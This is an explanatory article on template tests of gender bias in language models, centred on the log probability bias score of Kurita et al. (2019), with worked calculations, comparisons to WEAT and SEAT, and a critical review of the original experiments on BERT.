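# Template tests of occupational gender bias in language models: the log probability method of Kurita et al. (2019)

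## What is a template test, and why was one needed?

A template test gives a language model a short sentence with a gap, such as "[MASK] is a programmer", and compares the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the gap. Researchers use these tests to look for gender stereotypes that a model has learned from its training text. In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) turned the comparison into a single number, the log probability bias score, which also corrects for how likely each pronoun is when the occupation is hidden. They call the short sentence the template. "He" and "she" are the target words, which represent the groups being compared, and "programmer" is the attribute word, whose association with each group is being tested.

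Kurita et al. tested BERT, which Google had published the year before. BERT is a masked language model: Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it to predict hidden words from the words on both sides of them. It processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000. The training text came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). Devlin, Chang and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of those with a mask symbol, and adjusted the model until it was good at recovering the originals. Predicting a hidden pronoun in front of "is a programmer" is the same kind of task.

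For each gap, BERT computes one raw score $z$ per token in the vocabulary. A function known as the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and sum to one. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) reports that BERT assigns "He" a probability of 0.615 in "[MASK] is a doctor." The remaining 0.385 is spread over every other word in the vocabulary, including "She", "It", "This" and first names. The probabilities of "He" and "She" therefore need not sum to one, and both can be low in the same sentence.

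A generative model such as GPT, by contrast, predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so it cannot use an occupation named later in the sentence to fill a gap at the start.

### The older test, on word vectors

Before models like BERT, researchers looked for the same stereotypes in static word embeddings. These assign each word one fixed vector, a list of numbers that an algorithm computes from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. GloVe, a widely used example, has a version with 300 numbers per word, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

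Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), a bias test based on cosine similarity, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues published in 1998. In that test, a computer times people as they pair concepts, and they respond much faster when they find the two concepts similar. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

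The test needs four lists of words. In the illustration that Caliskan and colleagues use, the two target sets are occupations, $X$ (programmer, engineer, scientist) and $Y$ (nurse, teacher, librarian), and the two attribute sets are gender words, $A$ (man, male) and $B$ (woman, female). Kurita and colleagues later assigned the labels the other way round, with gender words as targets. For each word $w$ in the target sets, WEAT takes its average similarity to the first attribute set and subtracts its average similarity to the second:

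$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(\vec{w},\vec{a}) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

A positive value means that the word lies closer to the male words. The test statistic is the difference between the two target sets:

$$s(X,Y,A,B) = \sum_{w \in X} s(w,A,B) - \sum_{w \in Y} s(w,A,B)$$

Its size depends on how many words the lists contain and how widely the similarities spread, so Caliskan and colleagues also report an effect size, which divides the difference in means by the standard deviation over all the target words:

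$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose, for example, that "programmer" and "engineer" score +0.10 and +0.06, and "nurse" and "librarian" score −0.12 and −0.04. The means of the two pairs are +0.08 and −0.08, the standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.086, and $d$ is about 1.86. This is close to 2, the maximum for target sets of equal size. Small differences in similarity can therefore produce a large effect size, provided that the words within each set have similar scores.

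Whether such a gap could be luck is a matter for the permutation test. It pools the target words, divides them again into two equal sets in every possible way, and asks how often a reshuffled division gives a larger statistic than the real one:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of divisions with a larger statistic}}{\text{number of all divisions}}$$

(Caliskan and colleagues describe permuting the attribute words, but their formula reshuffles the targets.) The four words in the example can be divided into equal halves in only six ways, far too few to rule out chance, while two sets of eight allow 12,870 divisions. In practice, the p-value can be computed less directly. According to *Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022), Caliskan and colleagues fitted a normal curve to a sample of reshuffled statistics and read the p-value off the curve.

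Using WEAT on GloVe, Caliskan and colleagues replicated every human association they tried. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50, compared with 1.35 in the original human experiment. Male names, relative to female names, were closer to career words than to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the WEAT and human effect sizes directly, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words, not people.

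### Why it did not carry over to BERT

WEAT assumes that each word has one fixed vector, but BERT computes contextual representations, in which a token's vector changes with the words around it. For example, "stick" has different vectors in "a stick" and "let's stick to". Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, collected the vectors of the same words across many sentences in three models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. On average, the best single static vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors. Even the vectors for "the" and "of" varied greatly, so the variation extends far beyond words with two meanings.

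Ethayarajh also found that the vectors of all words in these models lie within a narrow cone, which makes cosine similarity hard to interpret. In the last layer of GPT-2, two words picked at random have, on average, almost perfect similarity. A cosine of 0.95 might therefore indicate a close association in one model but not in another.

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, tried to adapt WEAT to whole sentences. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into several bland sentences, such as "This is Katie." or "Katie is here.", obtains one vector for each sentence, and applies the WEAT formulas to those vectors. For BERT, they used the vector of a special token at the start of every input. They chose bland sentences so that the words around the inserted word would affect the result as little as possible.

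SEAT found much less bias in the newer models. On male and female names with career and family words, the effect size was 1.74 for plain averages of GloVe vectors and 0.08 for BERT. That might have been good news about BERT, had the results been coherent. Two of the tests are near twins: one measures whether male terms go with mathematics and female terms with the arts, and the other replaces mathematics with science. A sound instrument should give similar answers to both. May and colleagues got these p-values on the sentence versions:

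| Model | Mathematics v. arts | Science v. arts |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| BERT | 0.00001 | 0.14 |
| GenSen (a sentence encoder from 2018) | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| GPT | 0.89 | 0.0001 |

By the usual standards, BERT had an overwhelming gender association in one test and none worth reporting in the other. May and colleagues suggested that the sentences might be less neutral for the model than they look to a person, or that cosine similarity might be the wrong way to compare sentence vectors. They concluded that SEAT can show that a bias is present but not that it is absent, and that any biases it finds may not extend beyond the particular words and sentences in the test.

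Some of the disorder in these results came from a programming mistake. When Husse and Spitz reran the experiments, they found that the original code had passed ELMo each sentence as a single string instead of a list of words, so ELMo had returned vectors for single letters. Fixing this changed ELMo's effect size on the career and family test from −0.38 to 1.38. The mistake did not affect BERT, so the mismatch in the table remains. But BERT's scores changed too. On the same test, Husse and Spitz list an original effect size of −0.34 and obtained 1.05. They attribute the differences in their BERT results to cleaner templates and a different version of the model, though this is a very large change for such adjustments to produce.

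The choice of vector also affects the result. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed keeping the sentences but using the vector of the inserted word instead of the sentence vector. Husse and Spitz tried both on BERT with male and female names and a list of occupations. The effect size was 0.48 with sentence vectors and 1.03 with word vectors, and WEAT's formulas don't determine which of these measures BERT's gender bias.

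Kurita and colleagues found no significant bias in BERT when they ran WEAT on it themselves, so they used word probabilities instead of vectors. A masked language model produces a probability for every word that could fill a gap in a sentence, so a tester doesn't have to decide which layer, token or average represents "programmer". The tester still has to choose the wording of the sentence, as in SEAT.

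### Association, treatment and harm

Both WEAT and the template test are intrinsic measures, meaning they test the embedding or language model itself before it is used for a task. An extrinsic measure tests the output of a system that performs a task. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, give the example of coreference resolution, which involves working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", the person screaming is the farmer. If a system gets this right with "he" but wrong with "she", it performs worse on female farmers. For a hiring system, an extrinsic measure might compare how many qualified women and qualified men it rejects.

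Delobelle and colleagues use the same two words for the origin of a bias. They call it intrinsic if it enters during the initial general training, and extrinsic if it enters during fine-tuning, when developers train the model further on labelled examples of one task. The two usages can label the same bias differently, since a bias from the general training may well appear in the errors of a finished hiring system.

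Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that WEAT began as an indicator that word vectors reflect human associations. They write that other researchers later treated it as a predictor of what applications would do, "via a somewhat muddy logical journey". The template test uses WEAT's word lists, and it is similarly unclear whether its results only indicate associations in a model or also predict how applications will behave.

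The choice of measure depends on which harm the tester has in mind. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. Representational harm, which includes stereotyping, arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to acknowledge that it exists. Of the 146 papers on bias in language technology that they surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, and only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Some authors justified a measure of stereotypes by its imagined effect on résumé filters, without measuring that effect. Kurita and colleagues come close to this pattern. They did test one task, pronoun resolution, but their warning about résumé filtering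 rests on association scores alone.

Stereotypes can do harm even when nobody loses a job because of them. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) treats representational harm as often leading to allocational harm, but also as damaging in its own right, because a stereotype can serve to justify oppression. The two kinds of harm also don't correspond exactly to the two kinds of measure. For example, a writing assistant that turns every nurse into a woman does representational harm, but a tester would find it with an extrinsic measure, by reading the stories.

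Caliskan and colleagues had already distinguished association from treatment. They call a bias "stereotyped" when it comes from aspects of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and reserve "prejudiced" for actions taken on that basis. One of their tests draws on a field experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. European American names brought 50% more interview offers. Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on most of the same names and found that the European American ones lay closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. They regard this as support for the view that implicit bias helps to explain the employers' behaviour. It may be, but WEAT measured associations between word vectors, not decisions about applicants. A gap between "he" and "she" in front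 of "is a programmer" is likewise an association, and showing unequal treatment requires observing what a system does with it.

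## How is the log probability bias score computed?

The score takes two queries to the model, one with the occupation visible and one with it masked. For "he" and "programmer", the procedure of Kurita and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Write a template that contains both words, such as "he is a programmer".
2. Mask the target word and run the model on "[MASK] is a programmer". The probability of "he" in the gap is the target probability.
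3. Mask the attribute word too and run the model on "[MASK] is a [MASK]". The probability of "he" in the first gap is the prior probability.
4. Divide the target probability by the prior probability and take the logarithm. This is the increased log probability score for "he".
5. Do the same for "she" and subtract the result from the score for "he". The difference is the log probability bias score.

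In symbols, with $t$ for the target word and $a$ for the attribute word:

$$I(t,a) = \ln\frac{P_{\text{target}}(t \mid a)}{P_{\text{prior}}(t)} \qquad\qquad B(a) = I(\text{he},a) - I(\text{she},a)$$

Some details are easy to get wrong in code. The sentence in step 3 has two gaps, and the tester must read the probability at the pronoun's gap. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025), a Python package that includes the score, requires the user to specify that gap. The target word's spelling must also match an entry in the model's vocabulary. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (Tang and Jiang, 2022) looks up "he" in a version of BERT that ignores capitals but "He" in RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (Bartl, Nissim and Gatt, 2020) uses the natural logarithm, as do the examples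 below. Another base would only rescale the scores.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a model gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.06 when "programmer" is visible. When "programmer" is masked, the model gives "he" 0.30 and "she" 0.15.

$$I(\text{he}) = \ln\frac{0.60}{0.30} = 0.69 \qquad I(\text{she}) = \ln\frac{0.06}{0.15} = -0.92 \qquad B = 0.69-(-0.92) = 1.61$$

The word "programmer" doubles the probability of "he" and cuts the probability of "she" to two fifths of its previous value. A positive bias score means that the occupation shifts the balance towards "he", and a negative score means a shift towards "she".

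The same difference of 1.61 could also arise if both probabilities rose or both fell, so it helps to look at the two scores separately. Bartl and colleagues found that in English BERT, 20 occupations held almost entirely by men averaged 0.16 with male words and −0.83 with female words. Most of that 0.99 gap came from female words becoming less likely. The scale is also lopsided, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A word with a prior of 0.30 can score at most $\ln(1/0.30) = 1.20$, but its score has no lower limit.

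### The score as a change in log odds

Rearranging the four probabilities gives a form that is easier to reason about:

$$B(a) = \ln\frac{P_{\text{target}}(\text{he} \mid a)}{P_{\text{target}}(\text{she} \mid a)} - \ln\frac{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{he})}{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{she})}$$

Each fraction is the odds of "he" against "she". The score is the log odds with the occupation visible minus the log odds with it masked. In the example, the odds are 10 to 1 with "programmer" visible and 2 to 1 with it masked, so the score is $\ln 10 - \ln 2 = 1.61$. Tang and Jiang use the same quantity without the logarithms. They divide the he/she ratio by the prior ratio, which here gives $10 / 2 = 5$, and treat a result of 1 as fair, equivalent to a log score of 0.

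The softmax denominator also cancels, because it is the same for both pronouns in a given gap. The log odds are therefore the raw score of "he" minus the raw score of "she". Husse and Spitz got undefined results for rare words, whose probabilities were too small for the computer's number format. Using raw scores or log probabilities throughout avoids that problem.

The bias score does not measure the combined probability of the two pronouns. If the visible probabilities were 0.06 and 0.006 instead of 0.60 and 0.06, the score would still be 1.61, even though other words would have more than 93% of the probability. Tang and Jiang call the sum of the two pronoun probabilities the certainty and use it to judge how natural a template is for the model.

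Each increased log probability score has the form of a standard quantity from information theory, pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI measures how much the presence of one thing raises or lowers the probability of another. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (2021), which uses it to score analogies, defines it as a conditional log-likelihood minus a marginal one, where "marginal" means regardless of the other thing:

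$$\text{PMI}(t,a) = \ln P(t \mid a) - \ln P(t)$$

If the masked sentence is used to estimate the marginal probabilities of "he" and "she", the bias score is the PMI of "he" and "programmer" minus the PMI of "she" and "programmer". The true marginal probability of "he" would be its average over everything that could follow "is a", weighted by how common each continuation is. If some continuations raised the probability, others would have to lower it. BERT computes its prior in a separate query, and the result need not equal that average. Every continuation could therefore score on the same side of zero, so zero is a good neutral point only to the extent that the masked sentence is a good baseline.

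### What the prior changes

Suppose that a tester uses one template and that every occupation is a single token. The masked sentence is then "[MASK] is a [MASK]" for all of them, and the prior log odds are the same number every time. Write $L(a)$ for the log odds with occupation $a$ visible and $L_0$ for the log odds with it masked. For any two occupations $a$ and $c$:

$$B(a) - B(c) = \big(L(a) - L_0\big) - \big(L(c) - L_0\big) = L(a) - L(c)$$

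The prior cancels. Here is the example again with three more invented occupations, all with prior log odds of $\ln 2 = 0.69$:

| Occupation | "he" | "she" | Log odds, occupation visible | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| programmer | 0.60 | 0.06 | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| clerk | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| librarian | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| nurse | 0.05 | 0.50 | −2.30 | −3.00 |

The occupations have the same order and spacing in both columns, so the scores' correlation with an outside figure, such as the share of women in each job, is also the same. But the correction moves the zero point. "He" is more likely than "she" before "is a clerk", yet the bias score is negative because the lead of "he" is smaller than in the masked sentence. Two of the four occupations lean male without the correction, and only one does with it. The correction can therefore change the direction of a bias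 and the number of occupations that lean each way, but not whether one occupation is more male-leaning than another.

The prior also matters when a tester compares models or templates, since each has its own $L_0$. Tang and Jiang followed the scores of 923 professions through the later stages of five BERT training runs that differed only in their random seed. The amount of fluctuation differed noticeably from run to run when the scores included the prior, but most of that difference disappeared when the prior was left out. Tang and Jiang attributed the difference to the high variance of a prior estimated from a single template and warned against relying too heavily on such estimates.

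A small change in grammar can change the prior. Masking the occupation in "[MASK] is an engineer" leaves "[MASK] is an [MASK]", which is a different sentence from "[MASK] is a [MASK]" and has its own prior. A tester can either accept two priors or use one of them for every occupation.

### From single scores to an effect size

To compare their results with WEAT, Kurita and colleagues needed one number for two lists of attributes, such as career words and family words. Many target words in the WEAT lists made the templates ungrammatical, which made the probabilities lower and more erratic. So for the gender tests they used only "he", "she", "boys", "girls", "men" and "women", in templates such as "T likes A" and "T like A", where T is the target and A the attribute. They then computed the mean bias score for each attribute.

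With the two attribute lists written as $A_1$ and $A_2$, the effect size is

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{a \in A_1} B(a) - \text{mean}_{a \in A_2} B(a)}{\text{std-dev}_{a \in A_1 \cup A_2} B(a)}$$

This formula looks like the WEAT formula, but it takes the standard deviation over the attribute words instead of the target words, and the permutation test likewise reshuffles the attributes. Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The BIAS Detection Framework* that this is because too few target words remained, after so many omissions, to give a useful estimate of the spread.

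If "programmer" and "clerk" form one list and "librarian" and "nurse" the other, the means are 0.66 and −2.19, the standard deviation is 1.68, and the effect size $d$ is 1.70. The uncorrected log odds also give 1.70, because the correction for the prior subtracts the same constant from every score, which doesn't change the gap between the means, the spread, or the p-value. The same holds for several templates, provided that every attribute goes through all of them. The correction, which is the distinctive part of the method, therefore has no influence on the effect size as long as all the attributes share the same masked sentences.

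Researchers combine several target words in different ways. Puttick and colleagues average the increased log probability scores, which gives each word equal weight. Husse and Spitz add up the probabilities of all the words in a group before taking the logarithm, so the most probable word has the most influence. For example, if an occupation raises the probability of "he" from 0.30 to 0.60 but lowers that of "man" from 0.004 to 0.001, the male group scores −0.35 with the first method and 0.68 with the second. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method the tester used.

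A single difference is not enough to compare more than two groups, such as several religions. For this, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues include the Categorical Bias Score, which Jaimeen Ahn and Alice Oh proposed in 2021. It is the variance of the increased log probability scores across all the target words. With two words, it equals a quarter of the squared bias score, or 0.65 for "programmer". Because the difference is squared, the score shows the size of a gap but not its direction.

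### Occupations of more than one token

Many job titles are longer than one token, because they contain several words or because the tokenizer splits a word that isn't in the model's vocabulary. Bartl and colleagues replace each token with its own [MASK]. For "My son is a medical records technician", the sentence for the prior is "My [MASK] is a [MASK] [MASK] [MASK]".

This makes the prior depend on the length of the job title, because the number of masks gives the model information about the missing words. Three masks, for example, are unlikely to stand for "nurse". $L_0$ therefore has a separate value for each length and cancels only between occupations of equal length. Suppose that the prior odds of "he" against "she" are 2 to 1 with one mask and 3 to 1 with three. A one-token and a three-token occupation with identical visible odds would then differ by $\ln 3 - \ln 2 = 0.41$ in their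 bias scores. A ranking that mixes short and long titles can therefore change because of the number of masks alone.

There are ways around the problem, but each has a drawback. Bartl and colleagues shortened official job titles so that BERT's vocabulary was more likely to contain them, turning "Bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks" into "bookkeeper". That reduces the number of long titles but changes what the test is about. Tang and Jiang replaced the profession with a single mask, whatever its length. This keeps the prior constant, but the masked sentence no longer has the same length as the original. The single mask seems better for a ranking, because it can't itself add differences between professions.

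### Predicting the occupation from the pronoun

The tester can also mask the attribute instead of the group word and measure how much the group word raises the attribute's probability. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) uses the template "The [group] is [MASK]" and computes this increase for words such as "happy". It attributes this version to Kurita and colleagues, whose own procedure predicts the group word, so two papers that cite the same method may have measured different things.

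Here the prior is the probability of "programmer" in the second gap of "[MASK] is a [MASK]". It is the same for both pronouns and cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other:

$$B_{\text{rev}}(a) = \ln P(a \mid \text{he}) - \ln P(a \mid \text{she})$$

The reversed bias score therefore needs no prior, and a score of zero means that the occupation is equally likely after "He is a" and "She is a". If all of a model's probabilities came from one consistent joint distribution, the two directions would give exactly the same score by Bayes' theorem. In the worked example, "programmer" would then have to be five times as likely after "He is a" as after "She is a". The probabilities from a masked language model are not guaranteed to be consistent in this way. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* notes that PMI is symmetric in theory but not when language models are used to approximate it.

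Some researchers therefore compute both directions. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) does this for household objects and the rooms where they belong. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) does it for gender and occupations, and reports that both directions reveal similar biases in BERT. It calls masking the occupation the stronger diagnostic because this tests what a model produces from a gendered context.

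Long job titles are harder to score in this direction because the model has to predict the title, not just process a sentence in which it is hidden. BERT assigns probabilities to single tokens, so the tester must build a score for the whole phrase. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* uses one token per phrase, such as "curtain" for "shower curtain". *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) averages the log probabilities of all the tokens in the phrase.

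### Scoring whole sentences

A related family of tests scores sentences instead of single words. Its basic tool is the pseudo-log-likelihood. The tester masks one token at a time, records the log probability of the original token given all the others, and adds up the results:

$$\text{PLL}(S) = \sum_{s \in S} \ln P(s \mid S_{\setminus s})$$

Here $S_{\setminus s}$ is the sentence with token $s$ masked. The name includes "pseudo" because the terms don't combine into a true probability of the sentence. For that, the model would have to predict each token from the earlier ones only, but here it also uses the later ones.

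*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia et al., 2020) adapted this to 1,508 pairs of sentences that crowdworkers wrote about nine kinds of stereotype. The sentences in a pair differ only in the words that identify the group, as in "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". The tester masks the shared words one by one, such as "ran", "into" and "old", but never the group words. The result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyping sentence scores higher, and the ideal is 50%.

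Nangia and colleagues keep the group words visible and predict the rest of the sentence from them, so they never compare the group words' probabilities. They chose this direction to avoid a problem with word frequency. If the tester predicts the group words from the rest of the sentence, "John" may get a higher probability simply because it is the more common name in the training text. The target probability of Kurita and colleagues has the same weakness, which they address by dividing by the prior.

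A drawback is that irrelevant words enter the score. For "He is a programmer" and "She is a programmer", the sum includes the log probabilities of "is" and "a" as well as "programmer". Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, propose keeping only the word that carries the stereotype, which turns the measure into the reversed bias score. They tested the change on RoBERTa with gender sentences and with control pairs that had the opposite keyword, such as "strong" for "weak". The correlation between the original and control scores fell from 0.52 to 0.14, which is an improvement because a high correlation suggests that the scores reflect something other than the stereotype.

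Words of several tokens can also distort sentence scores. If a model splits "hygienist" into "hygien" and "ist" and only "hygien" is masked, the visible "ist" makes it easier to predict, which inflates the word's score. *AmchiBias* (2026), a test of stereotypes about identity groups in Goa, uses a corrected version by Carina Kauf and Anna Ivanova that also masks any later tokens of the same word. Another variant, All Unmasked Likelihood, masks nothing and averages the log probabilities of all the tokens in the sentence.

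Unlike CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet's single-sentence test for BERT scores only the words in the blank. It compares two attributes for the same group, such as "soft" and "determined" in "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys". This reintroduces the effect of word frequency, because one attribute may be more common whatever the group. Pikuliak and colleagues tested for this effect by swapping the genders in the sentences. RoBERTa gave the stereotypical word the higher probability in 71% of the original sentences and still did so in 64% of the swapped ones. The researchers therefore subtract the difference in log probability between the two attributes in the swapped sentence from the same difference in the original. The result is the difference between two reversed bias scores, one for each attribute. After this correction, the average for the gender sentences was still positive, at 0.18.

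## What did the 2019 experiments find, and were they replicated?

Kurita and colleagues ran three experiments on BERT. They compared their log probability score with WEAT on five sets of words, looked for a gender gap in a pronoun resolver built on BERT, and counted how many job titles, skills and character traits were associated more with men than with women. Husse and Spitz later repeated part of the first experiment, with mixed results.

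### The comparison with WEAT

To run WEAT on BERT, Kurita and colleagues needed a vector for each word. They put the word into a short template such as "T is A", masked the other slot, and took the vector from BERT's last layer. They left out target words that BERT's vocabulary lacks and kept the two target sets equal in size by discarding further words at random. They also ran WEAT on GloVe with the shortened lists, to check whether the cuts alone changed the result. These are the effect sizes, with an asterisk for p < 0.01:

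| Category | WEAT on GloVe | WEAT on BERT | New score on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers v. insects, pleasant v. unpleasant | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| European American v. African American, pleasant v. unpleasant | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Male v. female, career v. family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Male v. female, mathematics v. arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Male v. female, science v. arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

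None of the WEAT results on BERT were significant, while the new score's results were significant in all five categories. Kurita and colleagues concluded that their score is more sensitive and that WEAT doesn't work on BERT, at least with vectors built this way. Webster, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2019), in *Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns (GAP) Shared Task*, mention another team that found no significant bias in BERT with either WEAT or SEAT.

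The two methods differ much less in effect size than in statistical significance. The effect sizes average 0.75 for WEAT on BERT and 0.94 for the log probability score, and all of them are in the same direction as the human associations. On race, WEAT gives the larger effect.

A larger effect can fail a significance test that a smaller one passes if it rests on fewer words. WEAT's permutation test reshuffles the target words, and BERT's vocabulary contained only five of the African American names, so WEAT had ten names to reshuffle. The new score's test reshuffles the attributes, and there were about 50 pleasant and unpleasant words. If the division into two lists made no difference, the effect sizes from $N$ reshuffled words would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about $2/\sqrt{N}$. A one-sided p-value below 0.01 then requires roughly

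$$d > 2.33 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This comes to 1.5 for ten words, 1.2 for 16 and 0.7 for 50. An effect of 1.00 on ten names is well below 1.5. Kurita and colleagues give this explanation for GloVe, whose effect on the names was also not significant, but not for BERT.

Husse and Spitz also found significant effects using word vectors from BERT and the full lists of names, with effect sizes of 0.81 for race and 0.47 for career and family. Both are slightly smaller than the WEAT effects in the table. Much of WEAT's apparent failure on BERT therefore probably came from the shortened lists.

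The same rule of thumb raises doubts about the new score's gender results. The lists for career, family, mathematics, science and the arts have eight words each, so each gender test reshuffles 16 attributes and needs an effect of about 1.2 for a p-value below 0.01. The career and family effect is close, at 1.13, but the effects of 0.85 and 0.96 would give p-values of about 0.04 and 0.03. GloVe's effect of 1.06 for mathematics and arts is also based on 16 words, and it has no asterisk. The asterisks in the last column would make sense if the test counted each word once for each of its three templates, which would give 48 scores and lower the required effect to about 0.7. But that would treat sentences such as "T likes algebra" and "T is interested in algebra" as independent evidence, which they hardly are.

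The two methods also used different target words. WEAT represented racial groups with lists of names, while the new score used the words "black" and "white" in templates such as "the T person is A". "Flower" and "insect" replaced the names of species, and six words such as "he" and "girls" replaced the longer gender lists. The table therefore can't separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the words. It also doesn't test the correction for the prior, which cancels out of the effect size when all attributes share the same masked sentences. At most, the comparison supports using word probabilities rather than vectors, and the gap is smaller than Kurita and colleagues suggest.

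### The pronoun experiment

The second experiment used GAP, a dataset of 8,908 pronoun-name pairs from Wikipedia, with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. Each passage contains one pronoun and two names, and a system must decide whether the pronoun refers to the first name, the second or neither. In one passage, Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's team and moves back to the place "where she had spent her junior days", and the system has to link "she" to Fujisawa. *Mind the GAP* (2018), which introduced the dataset, found that existing systems did better on masculine pronouns.

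Kurita and colleagues used a classifier that Matei Ionita had posted on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. It takes BERT's vectors for the pronoun and the two names and passes them to a small neural network, which gives a probability for each of the three answers. The training set had 1,000 pronouns of each gender:

| Pronouns | Actually refer to neither name | Average probability of "neither" |
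|---|---|---|
| Male | 10.3% | 11.5% |
| Female | 9.8% | 13.9% |

The classifier overestimated "neither" by 1.2 percentage points for male pronouns and by 4.1 points for female ones. A permutation test on the difference between the two averages gave p = 0.007. Because the training set was balanced, Kurita and colleagues attributed the difference to BERT.

Using equal numbers of passages about men and women doesn't necessarily make the two sets equally difficult. Passages about women might mention more people, for instance, or more people of the same gender, which would make any classifier less sure of the answer. A fairer test would swap the genders in each passage and run the classifier on both versions, or give the same classifier vectors from a different model. The 2.4-point difference is also in average probability rather than accuracy, so it may change few answers. Kurita and colleagues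 give no accuracy figures by gender.

Other teams did report results by gender on the same data. *Resolving Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns with BERT* (Ionita, Kashnitsky and colleagues, 2019) describes several systems. One of them fed unmodified BERT vectors and some handmade features to a group of small networks. Its F1 score was 0.904 on masculine pronouns and 0.882 on feminine ones. F1 combines the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of the true links it finds.

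However, some of the labels were wrong. Participants in a Kaggle competition on GAP had proposed 158 corrections to passages in which the annotators had confused the two names. Of these, 66 were in the test set, and 39 of those involved feminine pronouns. With the corrected labels, F1 was 0.908 for masculine pronouns and 0.906 for feminine ones. Accuracy over all three answers, including "neither", was slightly higher for feminine pronouns (0.890 against 0.886).

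A small gap remained in the probabilities. Log loss, which penalises confident wrong answers, was 0.292 for masculine pronouns and 0.306 for feminine ones. The gap was wider, at 0.268 and 0.311, for BERT models that Ionita and colleagues had fine-tuned on the task. These corrections swap one name for the other, so they don't directly explain a difference in the probability of "neither", but they show that a gender gap on GAP can come from the labels as well as from the language model.

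The results of the competition, which attracted 263 teams, point in the same direction. Webster and colleagues report that each of the three prize-winning systems had an F1 score on feminine pronouns 0.99 times its score on masculine ones. All eleven teams whose methods they review used BERT, and few had made any special effort to remove gender bias. Developers were thus able to build resolvers on BERT that worked almost equally well for both genders, despite any associations BERT had.

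### Does the topic predict the errors?

Kurita and colleagues also asked whether the classifier was more likely to choose "neither" for a female pronoun when the passage was about a stereotypically male topic. This was their only direct test of whether the new score predicts a system's behaviour. The procedure had several steps:

1. An algorithm extracted 20 topics from the passages, each one a weighted list of words that tend to appear together. One topic begins with "match", "round", "second", "team" and "season".
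2. Kurita and colleagues computed the log probability bias score for the 15 most prominent words in each topic, using the template "[TARGET] are interested in [ATTRIBUTE]" with "men" and "women" as targets.
3. They added up these scores, weighted by the importance of each word, to get a bias score for the topic.
4. They added up the topic scores for each passage, again with weights.
5. They computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the passages' male bias scores and the probability that a female pronoun refers to neither name.

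The correlation was 0.207, with a p-value of $4 \times 10^{-11}$. This is a weak correlation, although Kurita and colleagues call the two quantities "highly correlated" in their introduction. The square of 0.207 is 0.043, so one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. The p-value is tiny because there were about 1,000 female pronouns, and with that many passages even a correlation of 0.09 would have been significant at the 0.01 level. The p-value is good evidence that the correlation isn't zero, but it doesn't show whether the correlation matters in practice.

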